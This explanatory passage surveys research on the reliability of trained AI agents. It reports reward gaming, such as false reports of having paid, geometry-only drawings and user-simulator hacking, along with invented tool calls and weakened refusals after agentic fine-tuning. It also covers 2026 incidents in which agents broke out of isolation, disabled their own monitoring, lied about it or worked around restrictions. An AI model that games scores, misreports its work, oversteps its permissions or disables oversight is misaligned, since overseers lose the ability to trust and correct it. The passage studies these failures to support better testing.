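Sometimes an agent should report that no suitable tool exists. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using requests based on 296 tools. Each request could be answered only with a tool that the researchers had withheld. In one version, the model had no tools and was asked questions such as what time it was in Park Forest Village. In the other, it had an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model judged whether the tested model had invented a tool or misused the one it had.

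The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tasks that need tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, and the other called tools directly:

| Version | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

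An ordinary benchmark would not have shown this, because the version that reasoned first scored 23.5% on BFCL's longer tool-calling tasks, up from 13.6%, and became only slightly worse at following instructions.

Yin and colleagues think the problem is most closely linked to the reasoning step, rather than to reinforcement learning in general. Comparing the two trained versions isn't quite a fair test of that, because the one that reasoned also learned far more of the training task. With a training score of 0.45, it may use tools more readily simply because training changed it more. But other experiments support their explanation. Training on school mathematics without tools also made the model invent tools more often. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, without changing its weights, raised its failure rate with an irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8%.

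The problem isn't inevitable. With no tool available, Qwen3-32B failed only 8.8% of the time even with reasoning switched on, far less than either version of the older model. One precaution is to include training tasks that the available tools can't solve and to reward the agent for saying so. Public collections of examples differ widely on this. According to Laskar and colleagues, the right response involves no tool call in 73% of Glaive's examples and 56% of ToolACE's, but in none of xLAM's.

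A harness can also help, however the model was trained. It can reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist and list the ones that do, so the agent sees the error and may be able to fix it. This doesn't help when the agent writes an invented result into its final answer or uses a real tool for the wrong purpose.

#### Calls that do nothing useful

Training can also lead an agent to use real tools unnecessarily. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward for using tools led a model to make noisy or redundant calls when it examined images. It often called the tool after giving its answer, which earned the extra reward without improving the answer. The search agents in Chen, Zong and colleagues' experiments also searched more than they needed to, although their reward didn't depend on tool use.

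On AppWorld, by contrast, training made LOOP's agent look up documentation more often and make fewer unsupported assumptions. The difference probably comes from the tests, which penalise unrequested changes, so an agent that guesses which contact is the roommate, for example, tends to lose its reward.

#### Knowing when it has failed

A wrong payment does more damage if the agent reports success. Rabanser and colleagues tested for a related problem by asking each agent, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Stated confidence matched the actual success rate better in recent models, especially Claude models, than in older ones.

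If an agent reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its confidence matches its success rate perfectly, but its reports don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. Agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures generally improved on customer service tasks. On GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, it didn't noticeably improve, and it declined in some of the newest models.

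These results compare released models, so they don't show what interactive training did to the accuracy of agents' reports. A direct test would take the same agent before and after training and compare its closing message with the state of the environment. AppWorld would suit this test, since its database records whether Alice received her $110.

### Learning the score instead of the task

Reward gaming follows from how training works. Suppose a developer scores the Maui errand by checking whether the agent's last message says it paid both friends. In the first of four attempts, the agent pays them and says so. In the second, it says so without paying, and in the last two it admits that it failed. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The true and false reports each get a leave-one-out advantage of 0.67, and the two admissions of failure each get −0.67.

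Training then reinforces a false report of payment just as it reinforces a real payment. An agent that falsely claims to have paid scores 1 every time, while one that tries to pay sometimes fails, so false claims can gradually replace real payments even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

#### A bicycle without a pelican

OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment* is a harmless example. A model must draw a pelican riding a bicycle by writing SVG, a text format that describes shapes, without seeing the picture. A program checks the geometry, such as whether the drawing has two level wheels of similar size, something joining them and a rider of reasonable proportions. A separate vision model can judge whether the picture looks like a pelican on a bicycle.

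The developers used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the geometry score alone. Two circles, a bar and a blob are enough for a perfect geometry score. In two runs, the average score on fresh drawings rose from 0.37 to 0.62 and 0.64, but the score given by the vision model stayed below 0.02 out of 1. The trained model had learned to write valid SVG and place bicycle-like shapes, but it hadn't learned to draw a bird.

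OpenEnv's documentation describes this as a poor measure of the task rather than a model subverting its goal. That seems right, because nothing in the reward required a pelican. Adding the vision model's score to the reward didn't help either. That score was almost always zero, so it gave GRPO no differences to learn from, and it reduced the weight of the geometry score, which the model had been learning from. The geometry score then failed to improve too. Before training, a developer should check how often the starting model earns credit from each part of the reward.

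#### Practising with one predictable customer

Gaming can also affect how an agent behaves outside the training environment. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training two customer-service agents with customers played by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They changed only the randomness of the customer model's replies, so that one agent had very predictable customers and the other had more varied ones.

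The agent trained with predictable customers earned higher rewards and improved faster. The researchers then tested both agents with customers played by GPT-4.1. In the retail tasks, this agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 updates and then fell sharply, while the other agent's score held steady or kept improving and eventually overtook it. With the training customers, played by DeepSeek, the first agent's score did not fall, so a developer who tested only with those customers would have kept training it.

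Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking", meaning that the agent learns phrasing that gets helpful replies from one particular model. The scores alone can't rule out a more innocent explanation, such as the agent getting used to one customer's way of writing. In either case, the reward rose while the agent got worse at serving other customers. The experiment doesn't show whether gaming one score makes an agent more deceptive in unrelated work. That concern is more serious and needs a separate test.

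### Requests that an agent should refuse

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later training for agent work may weaken that habit even if the new examples are harmless. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three open models on ordinary web tasks. They then tested the models on both ordinary and harmful tasks:

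| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer. The other two had almost never refused before training, so they probably completed more mainly because they had become better at using websites. For Llama, both the drop in refusals and the improved skill seem to matter. The percentages are consistent with 63 harmful tasks, which would mean Llama refused 15 fewer and completed 24 more.

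The results for code are worse. Hahm and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on programming tasks, and all five models then refused fewer harmful requests. Gemini's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%.

These models learned by imitating examples, so the study shows the risk of training an agent without safety examples, not a risk specific to reinforcement learning. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) examines reinforcement learning and scores refusals, the safety of answers and the safety of search queries separately. This is sensible because an agent that eventually refuses to answer may already have searched for harmful material.

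Safety training can also survive later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains remained. Before this training, the models had all had safety training for chat but scored poorly on safety as agents, so a model's good behaviour in chat may not carry over once it can act.

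Changes outside the weights can weaken refusals too. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested open, commercial and agent-trained models that can read images, and found that they refused harmful requests less often when they had tools. One likely reason is that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results fill the context. Repeating the request and image just before the final response partly restored the refusals.

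Hahm and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no retraining. They used an automated search to find a short prefix to place at the start of each of the agent's responses. The prefix raised refusals of harmful web tasks by an average of 68.3% and lowered performance on ordinary ones by 1.8%. They tested each candidate on both kinds of task during the search, which matters because a cruder prefix made the agent refuse many legitimate tasks.

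### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed that capable agents can overstep in ways that affect other people. In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, about OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

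In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic reported its own cases that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

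The incidents have no control group, so they can't show whether interactive training was the cause. The models had been trained by interaction, but they were also running in harnesses that gave them tools, instructions and access to other systems, so the training, the instructions or the permissions could be responsible. Training is a plausible cause, since agents that learn from scores might well learn how the scoring works, and agents rewarded for finishing tasks might treat restrictions as obstacles.

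Running an earlier version of the same model in the same harness would help, but it wouldn't be conclusive. A less capable model might stay within the rules only because it couldn't find a way around them. Investigators would also need to count how often each version tried to break the rules, including failed attempts.

### Problems with frozen weights

Frozen agents also have reliability problems, including sensitivity to wording. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each task in five ways without changing its meaning, for example by asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". They also made tools fail 20% of the time. Most models handled the tool failures well, but several lost accuracy when only the wording changed. The newest models were generally somewhat better.

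A developer who improves a prompt by testing it on one set of requests may be fitting the prompt to the wording of those requests. An agent trained by interaction can also become used to the phrasing of its training tasks. Developers could easily test either kind of agent for this by rewording the requests.

Another problem with learned context is that an error in the notes can affect every later task. If each note independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a playbook with 20 notes has a 64% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95^20). If the error is a wrong rule about payments, the agent may make the same mistake every time, and running it again won't reveal the problem.

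Even accurate notes can make an agent careless, as the transcripts did with the electricity bill in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment. But a developer can remove a bad note far more easily than they can remove a bad habit from a model's weights.

Frozen weights don't prevent reward gaming either. A program that rewrites prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones will also keep one that exploits a flaw in the scoring, as happened to some extent on Yang and Li's financial task. If a test checked only the agent's closing message, the winning prompt might tell the agent always to report success. Anyone who read the prompt could spot that instruction at once, but GEPA's prompts can be very long.

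Some limits work better outside the model. For example, a rule in the harness that blocks payments to an unmatched phone number applies equally to a trained agent, a frozen one and one with a misleading note. Such rules protect only against problems that somebody has anticipated, and only if the agent can't change them. The cases that OpenAI described in October are a reason to keep monitoring and permissions where the agent can't access them.

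### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of reliability would compare three versions of one model: the original, one with notes learned from a set of training tasks, and one with weights trained on the same tasks. All three would use the same harness, tools, permissions and turn limit. Zhu and colleagues' results show that the turn limit can change which version looks better. A fourth version could combine the notes with the trained weights.

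The tests should include tasks that no available tool can solve, harmful requests, and several wordings of each ordinary request. The models that play the customers and judge the results should differ from those used in training. For harmful requests, the researchers should record refusals, attempts and completed actions separately, so that they don't mistake greater skill for greater willingness to comply. They should also compare each closing message with what the agent did.

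Each version would attempt every task several times. With n attempts and c successes, the estimate of pass^k for a task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C again counts combinations. Six successes in eight attempts give an estimate of 21% for four successes in a row. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the number of successes task by task, with a statistical test for paired results. This can detect an improvement from one success in three to two, which a count of perfect records would miss. The researchers should also repeat the training and the note-writing, because a single run of either could be unusually good or bad.

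The test would still be necessary if the original model had a high pass@k score. Such a score shows that the model can sometimes find a solution, but as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, it neither predicts nor limits how well the model will do after training. After training, Zhai and colleagues' search agent solved more questions within 64 attempts but did slightly worse on single attempts.

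Testing for serious failures requires the largest samples. If an agent oversteps in 1% of attempts, there is a 61% chance (0.99^50) that 50 attempts will show no problem. A developer needs roughly 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Even a 1% rate would be far too high for an agent that handles payments, so 300 clean attempts would not justify removing the limits in the harness.
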